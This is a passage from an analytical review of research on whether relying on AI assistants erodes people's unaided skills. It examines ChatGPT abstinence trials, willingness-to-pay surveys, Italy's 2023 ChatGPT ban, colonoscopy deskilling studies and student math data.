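| Feeling autonomous | +0.18 | 3% |

The drop in loneliness is small. It would move a typical participant from the 50th percentile to about the 46th, and the reported figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about −0.19 to −0.01. General mood and wellbeing did not detectably change. The average gap in time spent socializing could be due to chance, but it widened significantly over the two weeks, as did the gap in the number of daily social contacts. This pattern fits people gradually rebuilding a habit better than a burst of novelty on the first day.

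Zhao and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT displaces small requests for help that used to bring people together. Some participants described asking relatives for recipes or thinking up ideas with colleagues, but only 7.7% of the written answers from the two-week group mentioned turning to people for something the participant would otherwise have asked an AI. More answers (9.2%) mentioned free time or fewer distractions from spending less time on a device, and 42% reported little or no change in their social lives. Asking people instead of an AI may therefore account for only part of the extra contact.

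The longer someone had held a ChatGPT account, the more their loneliness fell. This would fit with assistants slowly crowding out other habits, since long-standing users would have more to recover. But crowding out should affect heavy users most, and the number of minutes people spent with AI each day made no difference. People who signed up early may also differ from those who joined later. Because sign-up dates weren't randomly assigned, the result is worth further research but can't show that harm accumulates.

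Among participants who completed the final survey, 81% of the two-week group had stayed off AI the whole time, and 92% of the control group had stayed off it for their single day. The main comparison keeps everyone in their randomly assigned group, whether or not they complied, so it probably understates the effect of a full two weeks without AI.

Dropout is more worrying because only 74% of the controls completed the survey at the end of the two weeks, compared with 86% of the other group. The difference may be due to payment, since the controls had earned $5.71 for their day of abstinence while the others stood to earn $80. In the Facebook and Instagram trials, the gap was about two percentage points. If the controls who left were less lonely than those who stayed, the benefit of quitting would look larger than it was. Zhao and colleagues got similar estimates after reweighting the data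 to account for dropout, but reweighting can only correct for measured characteristics. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, funded the payments to participants through a research grant and had no role in the design or analysis.

### Feeling competent and being competent

The follow-up survey took place in a short post-period, the time after an experiment when all groups get the same product again, so any remaining difference reflects a lasting change in the people. Two weeks into the post-period, the two-week group felt more competent and autonomous than the controls. Neither difference had been significant while the group was abstaining.

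The trial gives no evidence that participants recovered any skill, because it didn't test them. They filled in a standard questionnaire about psychological needs, which measures whether people feel capable, and the Othello players described earlier showed that this feeling can differ greatly from actual performance. Participants also had their assistants back when they answered it, so those who felt effective may have been thinking of what they could do with ChatGPT as much as what they could do alone. Feeling more capable might still matter, for instance if it makes someone willing to attempt a task unaided, but that would also need to be tested.

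The same survey gives another reason for caution about self-reports. The two-week group reported spending much less time with AI than the controls did (−0.43 standard deviations). But usage records from the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT data showed no detectable difference between the groups, though these records are too noisy to prove the self-reports wrong. People who have just been paid to give something up may want to think they now need it less, and that wish could also affect how competent they say they feel.

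The experiment could fairly easily have included a skill test. Everyone had to go without AI for at least one day, so they could have done an unaided task then. A second task at the end of the fortnight, with AI switched off for both groups, would have shown whether two weeks without AI had restored any skills.

Even then, the trial would measure recovery, which is smaller than baseline erosion unless everything comes back. Suppose the worker in the example, who scores 50 unaided after a year of AI use, stops for two weeks and climbs to 53. The trial would find a benefit of 3 points, but the worker would still be 13 points below the never-user path. *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* (Felton, 2026) makes the general point that when teenagers quit social media after years of use, this does not reverse the effect of having joined, because some of what they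 picked up stays with them. A trial that finds little effect from quitting is therefore weak evidence that use had little effect.

Felton adds that a few years away may have a different effect from a few weeks, and that it is hard to guess whether the benefits would build up or fade once the novelty wears off. For skills, building up seems more likely, since relearning takes practice.

The University of Calgary's *How AI Chatbots Affect Cognition, Behavior, and Physiology across Access/Abstinence Phases* comes closer to measuring ability. Participants go through four phases over about two weeks: normal AI use, a block they can bypass, a complete block, and restored access. They answer brief questions three times a day and visit the laboratory five times for an hour or more of thinking tasks, wearing sensors that record brain activity, heart activity, breathing and pupil size. The university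 has closed recruitment but has posted no results on the study's page.

The bypassable phase is a clever addition because each time someone overrides the block, they reveal a task for which they had no acceptable fallback. The study's weakness is that, as the university describes it, everyone goes through the phases in the same order and no group keeps AI throughout. People usually get better at thinking tasks by the fourth or fifth attempt, and without such a group the researchers will struggle to separate that improvement from the effect of losing or regaining AI.

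### What people do in the first few days

The best source on how a working day changes without AI is a small diary study from KAIST, a South Korean university, because surveys of hundreds of people reveal little about this. For *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues asked frequent users of AI assistants to avoid them for four consecutive working days and to write a diary entry whenever they felt the urge to use one. Ten people provided usable data, including six students, a junior developer and a private English tutor. Abstaining was voluntary, and participants could use blocking software if they wanted. The study had no control group, so its value is in describing what can happen.

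Some participants put work off or gave it up. One said they had postponed tasks and planned to start them now that the study was over. Another gave up on organizing information, which she would normally have left to the assistant. Others did the work to a lower standard, including a graduate student who stopped polishing her English in emails to her professor. Several had underestimated how long tasks would take, and the tutor worked overtime to find teaching materials.

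These reactions cast doubt on one of the more reassuring results from the ChatGPT trial. Zhao and colleagues found no detectable change in the time people spent working, but they did not measure what got done. Participants can report the same hours while doing less, doing it less well, or saving the hard parts until the block is lifted. Postponement is a particular problem for short trials because people can put off a task for four days, perhaps even fourteen, but rarely for a year. A short trial may therefore not show how badly they would do the task without AI, or how they would eventually learn to manage it.

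The diarists found it harder to ask other people for help than the ChatGPT trial might suggest. They assumed that others would find their questions tiresome, and one feared being seen as a "finger princess" or "finger prince", Korean slang for someone who asks what they could easily have looked up. Before the study, one participant preferred another chatbot to a person for a second opinion. Two who had to ask someone during the break found the answers more helpful than an assistant's. Four days may be too short for the reluctance to fade, which would fit with social contact continuing to grow over the two weeks of Zhao and colleagues' study.

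Search engines were also still available, but the participants had lost patience with them. Choosing and revising keywords had once seemed straightforward, but now felt like too much work. In such cases, the fallback still exists and the person could probably still use it, but they are less willing to make the effort.

All ten participants believed that AI had held back their skills. The developer described himself as one "who can't even catch a bug". Oh and colleagues nevertheless interpret the difficulties as signs that people had reorganized their work around a tool they expected to have, rather than as skill loss. Both explanations could be true, and four days of diary entries can't separate them. During the break, participants also understood their own reasoning better and felt that the results belonged to them. People sometimes let a skill go on purpose. Having less capacity made some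 participants decide which skills were worth keeping, and one researcher concluded that writing code from memory was not one of them.

### Why the price of quitting is a poor measure of benefit

Economists often treat the smallest payment someone would accept to give up a free product as its value to them. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked American users whether they would hypothetically give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for a randomly chosen amount between $1 and $500. They estimated that users would require an average of $98 in July 2025 and $124.50 in March 2026. The median rose from about $3 to $11, so a minority of users accounts for most of the total. The researchers multiplied the average by the number of users to get a benefit of $172 billion a year, up from $116 billion, which they interpret as a large gain in welfare.

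A person deciding how much to charge for giving up the assistant compares life with it to life without it now. That difference is the session gain, which rises when the product improves or the alternatives get worse. Suppose each point of performance is worth $5 a month to the worker in the example. On the first day the assistant adds 20 points, so the worker would want $100 to give it up. After a year it adds 32 points and the price is $160. Of that $60 increase, $10 comes from better assisted work and $50 from the worker's own decline. The price rose by 60% even though the net gain fell by a fifth over the same year, from $100 to $80.

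The 27% rise in the survey isn't necessarily due to erosion, since the models improved a great deal over those eight months and people found new uses for them. The survey can't show how much each cause contributed, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate leaves out any "loss or gain of expertise". Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?* reports that individual valuations fell slightly between March and July 2026. That doesn't prove AI had become less useful, because an assistant that taught its users to manage without it would also lower the price.

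The length of the break also matters. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think that people might demand more than twelve times the monthly sum to go without AI for a year. That would be right if missed work piles up. But the monthly sum also covers the awkward first days of working without AI, and someone who expected to regain old skills within a few months might accept less than twelve times as much. In the Facebook trial before the 2018 midterms, people valued the site less after four weeks away from it.

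Alternatives can also get worse because of what other people do. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students. TikTok users valued four weeks of access at $55 on average if everyone else stayed on it, and at $39 if many other students on their campus left. But the same users would have paid $24 on average to have TikTok removed from the whole campus, themselves included. Students who were asked the same questions about map apps wanted to keep them, so the TikTok users weren't simply hostile to apps.

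*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2023) argues that the usual price compares using a product with the wrong alternative. A student who names a sum for quitting alone imagines being left out while everyone else keeps using the product. That can be worse than a world without the product, so people may pay to keep something they wish did not exist. Firms can profit from this by making life harder for non-users, which raises demand just as a better product would.

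In *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025) asked parents of teenagers how much they would pay for a three-month premium AI subscription for their child, with real money at stake. The amount rose by more than 60%, or about $11, as the share of other teenagers using AI went from 20% to 80%. The subscription was identical in every case, and follow-up experiments indicated that parents would pay more because they feared their own child would fall behind, not because wider use improved their opinion of AI.

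The researchers also told some parents about the Turkish school trial, in which pupils who had practised with an unrestricted chatbot did worse on the exam. Those parents became much more pessimistic about what AI does to students' skills. They offered just as much for the subscription as the other parents did, but 57% of them would have preferred a world in which no students used AI, compared with 44% of the others. The amount people will pay for AI can therefore stay the same even when they come to believe it is more harmful.

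Rivalry over grades is a different mechanism from losing a skill or a helpful colleague, and nobody in this experiment had to give anything up. But the experiment does show that the payment people want for quitting can rise by more than half without any change in the product. The closest parallel for an AI assistant is an office where everyone now asks a chatbot instead of a colleague. A worwho quits alone will find colleagues out of the habit of answering questions, and will want more money to quit. If the whole office stopped at once, the habit might return. One KAIST diarist guessed that discussions between people would become more active if the break lasted a year. A trial could test this by randomly assigning whole teams or schools to stop together. Felton recommends such group-level trials for widespread access to generative AI as well as for social media.

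### Who takes the money

A deactivation experiment can only include people who agree to stop, and the payment affects who agrees. Zhao and colleagues screened 7,900 ChatGPT users; 2,895 would accept $40 a week, and 1,250 met all the criteria. In the Facebook and Instagram trials, fewer than 1% of the people invited completed the experiment, mostly because few people click on an invitation to a research study. Allcott and colleagues adjusted for observable differences, such as education and political party, and caution that their findings apply directly only to people who would accept the payments.

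With AI, the people whose unaided skills have eroded most may be the most likely to refuse to take part. At $5 a month for each point the assistant adds, the worker who has slipped to 50 unaided would want $160 a month, or about $37 a week, and would join a trial that pays $40 a week. A colleague who performs just as well with the assistant but has slipped to 40 without it would want about $48 a week and would stay out. Some software developers have turned down studies that would require them to work without AI. Timing can also keep people out, since one of the KAIST students would not have taken part if a coding assignment had been due that week.

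Recruitment can also bias the results in the other direction. People who already feel they rely on ChatGPT too much will accept less money to stop using it, and may welcome a reason to call a friend instead. If they are overrepresented, the trial will overstate how much a typical user would gain from a break. It is hard to know which bias is larger in Zhao and colleagues' sample.

Researchers could randomly offer some users $20 a week to stop, others $40 and others $150, then check whether quitting has different effects on people who would accept only the higher sums. This would be expensive, and it would still miss employees who could not accept any offer because their jobs require AI. An outage or a ban takes the assistant away from these employees too, because it doesn't depend on their agreement.

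## Outages, bans and professionals working without their AI

People also lose access to AI without agreeing to it. Services go down, governments block them, and some clinics switch their AI off on certain days. Researchers who study these events can watch people do their real jobs, where a mistake may delay a product or leave a cancer undetected.

Outages and bans rarely remove AI access at random, so other events can distort the comparison. Researchers also usually don't know how well people worked before they started using AI. Without that baseline, they can measure only the session gain, which is how much better people work with the AI than without it. That gain can be large even when people have lost no skill.

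### Outages

An outage affects many users at once, for reasons unrelated to their work. *AI Downtime as Digital Disruption* (2026) treats the worldwide ChatGPT outage of December 2024 as a natural experiment, but its evidence comes from Reddit discussions, in which users expressed frustration and anxiety, made jokes and described how they were coping. The study does not measure how much work people did or how well they did it. The discussions also probably underrepresent people who calmly switched to a search engine, since they had less reason to post.

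Output data from short outages would be of limited use, because someone who expects the service back within the hour can take a break until it returns. A ban that lasts for weeks is harder to wait out.

### Italy's ChatGPT ban

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and access returned four weeks later. Developers in nearby countries kept access throughout, so researchers can make a difference-in-differences comparison by taking the change in Italian developers' output and subtracting the change among developers elsewhere. This removes the effect of anything that affected both groups equally, but not of other events that affected only Italy. The output data come from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, which records the time of every public action.

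Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared over 8,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France. They reported that Italian output fell by around 50% in the first two business days of Italy's ChatGPT ban and then recovered. The 50% figure covers only one measure of output, the chance that a user published a release (a packaged version of a program that others can download). Users did this on about 2.4% of days, and the ban lowered that by 1.2 percentage points. The margin of error is wide, and the true fall could be anywhere from about 10% to 90%.

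The drop appeared only among users who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile. Even for them, broader measures such as the number of code changes showed no significant effect. Developers can also easily postpone a release for a day or two, so the drop may reflect little more than a short delay.

The same economists, Kreitmeir and Raschky, replaced this paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). They studied more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison countries and looked at four working days on each side of the ban. They changed the main measure from releases to whether a user had done any productive coding on a given day, and they divided users by the age of their accounts.

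Across all users, the ban had no significant effect on output. Experienced users, with accounts from before 2017, were somewhat less likely to close issues, which are reports of bugs or requests for changes. Users with newer accounts became about 2 percentage points more likely to do productive work on a given day, from a base of 23%, and project owners accepted more of the changes they proposed. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT often gave wrong code in early 2023 and beginners struggled to notice, or that ChatGPT may have been a distraction. If either explanation is right, the session gain for beginners was negative.

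Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) came to the opposite conclusion about beginners in *Beyond Code*. They followed 88,022 open-source developers in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks, including the four weeks after access returned. During the ban, Italian developers' weekly output of new projects, code changes and proposed changes fell by 6.4% overall and by about 15% among the newest quarter of users. Overall output returned to its earlier level after the ban.

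| | Kreitmeir and Raschky, first analysis | Kreitmeir and Raschky, second analysis | Bonabi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compared Italy with | Austria, France | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Part of the ban behind the main result | First two working days | First four working days | All four weeks |
| Main measure | Publishing a release | Any productive work that day | Contributions per week |
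| Overall effect | About −50%, only for users with an affiliation | Not significant | −6.4% |
| Newer users | Not significant | More active | About −15% |

Bonabi and colleagues attribute the difference to their longer study period, because software takes shape over weeks. That can't be the whole explanation, because they estimate a fall of about 8% in the first week. The studies also define beginners differently. One counts an account opened in 2017 as less experienced, while Bonabi and colleagues would probably place it in their middle group, but they found no increase in output in that group either. The choice of comparison countries and statistical adjustments may also matter. For now, even the direction of the effect on beginners is uncertain.

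If the ban caused the fall in output, output should have recovered when the ban ended, and overall it did. The newest users were still about 8% below their earlier level in the following four weeks, though this result passes only a lenient statistical test. Bonabi and colleagues attribute the shortfall to a lasting disruption of these users' workflows. But since the users had ChatGPT again, something else could also have been holding back new Italian developers that spring.

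Bonabi and colleagues also report that Italian developers took up 8.4% fewer new programming languages during the ban, another result that passes only a lenient test. They call this skill acquisition, but they counted a language as acquired when it first appeared in a developer's projects, and developers can publish ChatGPT-written code in an unfamiliar language. The measure is therefore weak evidence of what developers could do in that language on their own.

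### Workarounds and a very new habit

Many Italians could get around the ban with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. Kreitmeir and Raschky found a sudden jump in Google searches for VPNs and in the use of Tor, a network that hides users' locations. GitHub Copilot, which completes code as programmers type, also kept working. Kreitmeir and Raschky say that Claude and Bard were still accessible too, but Bonabi and colleagues give later dates for the two chatbots' European launches and conclude that nobody could have switched to them.

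Both teams point out that their studies probably understate the effect of losing AI if some people in the Italian group still had it. Bonabi and colleagues also tested whether people switched to Copilot. Output fell by 5% in projects written in languages that Copilot fully supported and by 8.5% in projects in other languages. They consider these drops similar enough to rule out a large shift.

Workarounds can also exaggerate the loss. In their first paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky thought developers had probably lost output because they were spending time regaining access. A developer who spends the morning setting up a VPN writes less code that day, whatever their unaided ability.

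Even a perfectly enforced ban would have revealed little about erosion. ChatGPT had been public for only four months, so its keenest users had had little time to forget anything and still had their old forums and habits. The comparison group was also unsuitable, because French developers could still use ChatGPT. The gap between them and the Italians therefore measures the session gain, meaning what the tool added at the time. To estimate erosion, researchers would have to compare the Italians with developers who had never adopted ChatGPT.

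A similar ban today would come after years of use and might cause a much larger drop. But the tools are also far better than in 2023, so researchers could not tell from the drop's size how much came from lost skill.

### Colonoscopies on days without AI

Unlike the other studies, a study of Polish doctors includes a record of their performance from before they had AI. In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

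In late 2021, four Polish colonoscopy centres introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen, as part of a trial that switched it on for some days and off for others. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) used the centres' records to compare colonoscopies from the three months before the AI arrived with those done on AI-free days in the three months after. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after the introduction, while doctors were getting used to the system.

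The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had almost 28 years of experience on average. Before the AI was introduced, they found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients. After it was introduced, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without it, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

On the days with AI, the rate was 25.3%. If the earlier 28.4% is a fair estimate of the never-user path, the terms of the worked example take these values:

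| | Calculation | Percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Session gain | 25.3 − 22.4 | 2.9 |
| Net gain | 25.3 − 28.4 | −3.1 |
| Baseline erosion | 28.4 − 22.4 | 6.0 |

A clinic that compared only its AI days with its other days would conclude that the system raised its adenoma detection rate by 2.9 percentage points, even though it was finding adenomas less often than before the system arrived. Budzyń and colleagues have the same concern about randomised trials of these systems. If the doctors in a trial also use AI on other patients, their unaided detection rate may already have dropped, which would make the AI look more useful than it is.

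### What else could explain the fall

These figures assume that detection would have stayed at 28.4% if the AI had never arrived. Nobody knows whether it would have, because no centre without AI served as a comparison over the same months. Suppose something unrelated to AI lowered detection by 5 points that winter. The never-user path would then be 23.4%, erosion would be only 1 point, and the net gain would be 1.9 points.

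The detection rate on AI days is somewhat suspicious because it was lower than the earlier rate without AI. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by about 8 points. The doctors may have become less thorough on all days, or the patients or working conditions may have changed.

Working conditions changed when Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022. The suspension freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Busier doctors may inspect the bowel less carefully, and the records did not include how long they spent inspecting it.

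The mix of patients also changed. The later group had a median age of 59 instead of 62, which would tend to lower detection, and a larger share of men, which would tend to raise it. Adjusting for age, sex and symptoms left the estimate almost unchanged. But the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients, so the adjustment could not correct for any unrecorded differences in why patients were examined.

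The choice of which procedures to do without AI is less of a concern, because the date determined whether the system was on and the equipment switched it on or off automatically. Doctors could not save it for difficult patients. This makes the comparison between AI days and other days fairly trustworthy, but it doesn't strengthen the comparison between autumn and winter.

By a rough calculation, the five women among the 19 doctors also account for about two thirds of the overall fall. Their rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a decline that chance could explain. Budzyń and colleagues note that the centres with the highest initial rates fell furthest, as would be expected if some of them had had an unusually good autumn.

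### Forgetting or inattention

If the AI did cause the fall, it probably wasn't because the doctors forgot their skills. They had decades of experience and kept practising without AI, performing 648 such colonoscopies in the second period, about four fifths as many as in the first. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to the system become less motivated and less focused when it is off. They point to an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when AI was marking growths. Doctors who have learned to wait for the marker may keep waiting when the AI is off, much like the students who had planned to work with ChatGPT and then lost it.

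The distinction matters for the remedy, because attention might recover in days. It matters less to the patient. The study gives little sign that doctors missed the most dangerous growths, but the numbers are too small to be reassuring on their own. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy stayed at about 0.06, and doctors found six cancers before the AI was introduced and eight afterwards.

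Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offered a more benign interpretation in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter to the journal. They argue that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, professionals practise that part less and turn their attention to other parts. An endoscopist might scan each image less closely but take more care to expose the whole surface of the bowel. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills needed when the AI is absent or wrong. They recommend regular practice without AI and separate records of performance with and without it.

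Another letter pointed out that the detection rate left out sessile serrated lesions, growths that look quite different from ordinary adenomas. In their published reply, three of the study's authors agreed that any loss could be larger for these lesions, which take more mental effort to spot. They described the study as hypothesis-generating and said the field still needed to find out whether the effect was real. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, likewise classes the result as a "signal", its term for evidence that comes from a single study or from a design open to other explanations.

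### Follow-up in Norway and Japan

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026), from Norway, is the most direct follow-up. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues planned the study in advance and followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

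| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group's performance differed significantly between the first and last phases after the researchers adjusted for changes in the patients. Pedersen and colleagues conclude that they observed no gain or loss in unaided skill.

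This does not refute the Polish result. The estimate for the experienced doctors is imprecise enough to allow for a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The Norwegian measure also excludes polyps under 5 millimetres. Detection of advanced adenomas held steady in Poland, so the loss there may have been in small growths. AI had not detectably helped the experienced Norwegian doctors, who may have paid it little attention and so never come to rely on it.

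Another difference is that the Polish doctors alternated between days with and without AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it and had months to readjust. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear after the AI is gone. That would fit a lapse of attention better than a lost skill. They could use their own data to test whether the loss is temporary, by comparing each doctor's performance in the first few weeks after removal with later weeks.

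The lack of change among the less experienced doctors is harder to interpret. On average, their last phase came about 17 months after their first, and doctors early in their careers might be expected to improve in that time. If they would have improved without AI, then using it kept them from gaining some skill (never-skilling), even though their results did not change. However, Pedersen and colleagues cite earlier research in which trainees' detection levelled off after about 300 procedures, so these doctors may have had little room to improve. Only a comparison with similar doctors who never had AI could settle this. Three of the seven also performed fewer than 30 colonoscopies each in the last phase.

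A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues followed doctors at one centre for three years. *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), an editorial on the study, reports that detection in procedures without AI did not decline, and that doctors who started with high detection rates improved. The editorial calls this robust evidence against deskilling, but notes that the study team included developers of the AI system. Doctors could also have improved for other reasons over three years, which could mask a loss of skill.

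*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the same data, points out that doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in the procedures without AI. The letter suggests that the system distracts doctors with trivial growths, which would be a problem with how they perform with AI, not a loss of skill. Alternatively, the patients examined without AI may have had more disease to find, in which case the stable unaided detection rate would also be less reassuring.

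Budzyń and colleagues called for randomised crossover trials, in which doctors would work both with and without AI, in random order. Neither the Norwegian nor the Japanese study used this design.

### Some skills fade faster than others

Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026) describes a 2018 study of accountants who had relied for more than a decade on an automated system that did not use modern AI. When they lost access to the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Ordinary forgetting is a plausible explanation for the accountants, but not for endoscopists who had used AI for three months.

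The best-known precedent is an aviation study, *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014), in which 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact, even among those who said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

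The experiment had no group of pilots who had never used automation, so it compares one skill with another and cannot measure total erosion. Manual control may also decay. In their reply to the letters, the Polish researchers cite a 2016 study as evidence that heavy automation had weakened pilots' manual skills.

One skill can decline while another holds, which affects how researchers should test people who lose access to an AI. A pilot who lands smoothly by hand can appear fully competent until an instrument fails. A programmer may still write correct code from memory but have become slower at finding faults in other people's code. The colonoscopy studies measured only whether doctors found growths, and the Italian studies mostly counted contributions, so either measure could stay level while a less visible skill declined.

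## Comparing large populations over several years

The Polish colonoscopy study had no comparison clinic without AI, so it could not show how detection would have changed without AI. Schools are better suited to such a comparison because they regularly test many pupils without AI and keep the results. Two studies from 2026 use such records. One covers mathematics students on an American learning platform between 2015 and 2025, and the other covers most secondary-school pupils in a Chinese county over 30 months. Nobody assigned these students to use or avoid AI, so the researchers had to find a substitute for a control group without AI.

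### From a snapshot to a change over time

Students who say they don't use AI are the obvious stand-in for a holdout group. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, asked about AI in the 2025 round of PISA, its international test of 15-year-olds. *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)* reports that students who used AI for specific schoolwork tasks, such as summarising texts, scored about 20 points lower in science than students who did not, a gap of roughly one school year. But The Star's *School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns* (2026) reports that, in the same survey, students who use AI once or twice a week tend to outperform both those who use it less and those who use it daily.

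Neither pattern shows how using AI affected students. Some may turn to AI because they are already struggling, and those who use it once a week may be better organised.

A difference-in-differences comparison, like those used to study Italy's ban, removes any gap that existed from the start:

effect = (users' score after − users' score before) − (non-users' score after − non-users' score before)

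For the unaided scores in the worked example, this calculation gives (50 − 60) − (66 − 60) = −16, which is the baseline erosion with a minus sign. Replacing the 50 with the worker's assisted score of 82 gives +16, the net gain. Whether a study measures baseline erosion or net gain therefore depends on whether the AI users take the test with AI.

The result is right only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without AI, an assumption called parallel trends, though they can start at different levels. Suppose the worker was losing interest in the job and would have reached only 62 without AI, while the comparison group reached 66. The true erosion would be 12 points, but the calculation would still give 16. Researchers can check whether the groups changed by similar amounts before the AI arrived, but not whether they would have continued to without it.

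### Word problems and graph problems

Non-users are also becoming scarce. Only 14% of the students in the PISA survey said they never or almost never used AI for schoolwork. Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, avoided the need for a non-user group by comparing two kinds of mathematics problem.

The data come from ALEKS, an online platform that more than four million students use each year. A student can paste an ALEKS word problem into a chatbot and copy back the answer within seconds. Graph problems require students to read a plot and draw on it with an on-screen tool. FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI* notes that a student could upload a screenshot of a graph problem but would still have to redraw the answer in ALEKS.

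Rismanchian and colleagues used 3.2 million learning interactions, from fifth grade to college algebra, to calculate the average time students spent on each topic in each quarter. They adjusted for some topics always taking longer and for anything that sped up or slowed down all topics in a given quarter. They then estimated how fast the gap between time spent on word problems and time spent on graph problems widened after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Among college students, time on word problems fell by 2.8% a quarter relative to graph problems, which compounds to 26.9% over eleven quarters.

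| Students | Change in time on word problems, relative to graph problems | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth grade | −1.3% | −8.8% to +6.7% |
| Middle school | −9.0% | −14.9% to −2.9% |
| High school | −31.3% | −37.3% to −25.4% |
| College | −26.9% | −34.2% to −19.0% |

Time on graph problems stayed about the same. The differences between age groups are also consistent with AI use, since older students do more of their work alone and have freer access to chatbots.

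But the two kinds of problem were not on parallel trends before ChatGPT. High-school students had been getting about 0.5% slower each quarter at word problems relative to graph problems, and college students about 0.7% slower. If that drift would otherwise have continued, the true falls are larger than the table shows, at about 37% for high-school students and 36% for college students. Rismanchian and colleagues call this extrapolation a strong assumption, because the earlier movement looks partly cyclical, and they treat the study-time results only as supporting evidence.

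A student who gets a clear explanation from a chatbot may learn the same thing in less time, so the researchers also looked at test results.

### The same questions with and without supervision

More than 400 American colleges use an ALEKS placement test to decide which mathematics course new students can start with. Some students take it at a testing centre with a human supervisor, and others take it unsupervised. Rismanchian and colleagues compared 12.2 million response times from the two settings. After ChatGPT's release, the time students spent on word problems relative to graph problems fell by 11.6% in unsupervised tests but did not change in supervised tests (confidence interval −3.0% to +3.1%). If students had simply become quicker at word problems, their times would have fallen in supervised tests too.

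Accuracy is harder to compare because the test is adaptive, choosing each question based on the student's earlier answers. Weaker students get easier questions, so the share answered correctly is a poor measure of ability. But about one question in 30 is an extra one chosen at random. Rismanchian and colleagues used only these random questions, mostly from a second sitting that students take after practising on the platform, and call this a measure of retention. The restriction makes the comparison fairer but leaves only 6,698 supervised answers to 66 questions over 22 quarters, an average of fewer than five per question per quarter.

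On these supervised questions, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems over the eleven quarters. Odds are the number of right answers for each wrong one, so a student who used to get 80% right had odds of 4 to 1. A 25% cut makes them 3 to 1, or 75% right. A fall from about 80% to about 60%, which FutureEd gives as the equivalent, would cut the odds by more than 60%.

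The confidence interval is wide. The odds after eleven quarters could be anywhere from 0.56 to 0.98 times their earlier level, so the student who used to get 80% right might now get anywhere from 69% to almost 80%. The researchers also shuffled the "word problem" and "graph problem" labels at random 1,000 times to see how often chance alone would produce an effect this large. It did so in 5.6% of the shuffles, or 2.7% when they swapped labels only between questions of similar difficulty. These results fall on either side of the usual 5% threshold, so the evidence is borderline.

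In unsupervised tests the odds instead rose by 85%, based on 3,223 answers. Rismanchian and colleagues put great weight on this reversal because, they argue, a new curriculum or a weaker intake of students should have moved both sets of results in the same direction.

The reversal is good evidence that students used AI during unsupervised tests, but weaker evidence that AI use during practice caused the supervised decline, because the two changes could have separate causes. The OECD reports that average reading scores in OECD countries fell by 28 points between 2015 and 2025, while mathematics scores fell by 22. Word problems require more reading than graph problems do, so weaker readers might do worse on them at a testing centre whether or not they had practised with a chatbot. Supervised results on the two kinds of problem did not diverge before ChatGPT, which counts against this explanation.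 But the supervised data go back only to mid-2020 and include so few answers per quarter that the researchers could have missed a modest divergence.

Rismanchian and colleagues also never observed AI use directly. The study-time figures come from different students than the retention figures, so nobody can check whether the students who rushed through practice were the ones who later got the questions wrong. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS.

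### When chatbots can read graphs

The comparison depends on students doing graph problems themselves. A language model sorted the questions into the two kinds and agreed with a human expert on 86 of 100 questions. Random sorting errors make the two groups more alike, so they would shrink the estimated effect rather than create a false one.

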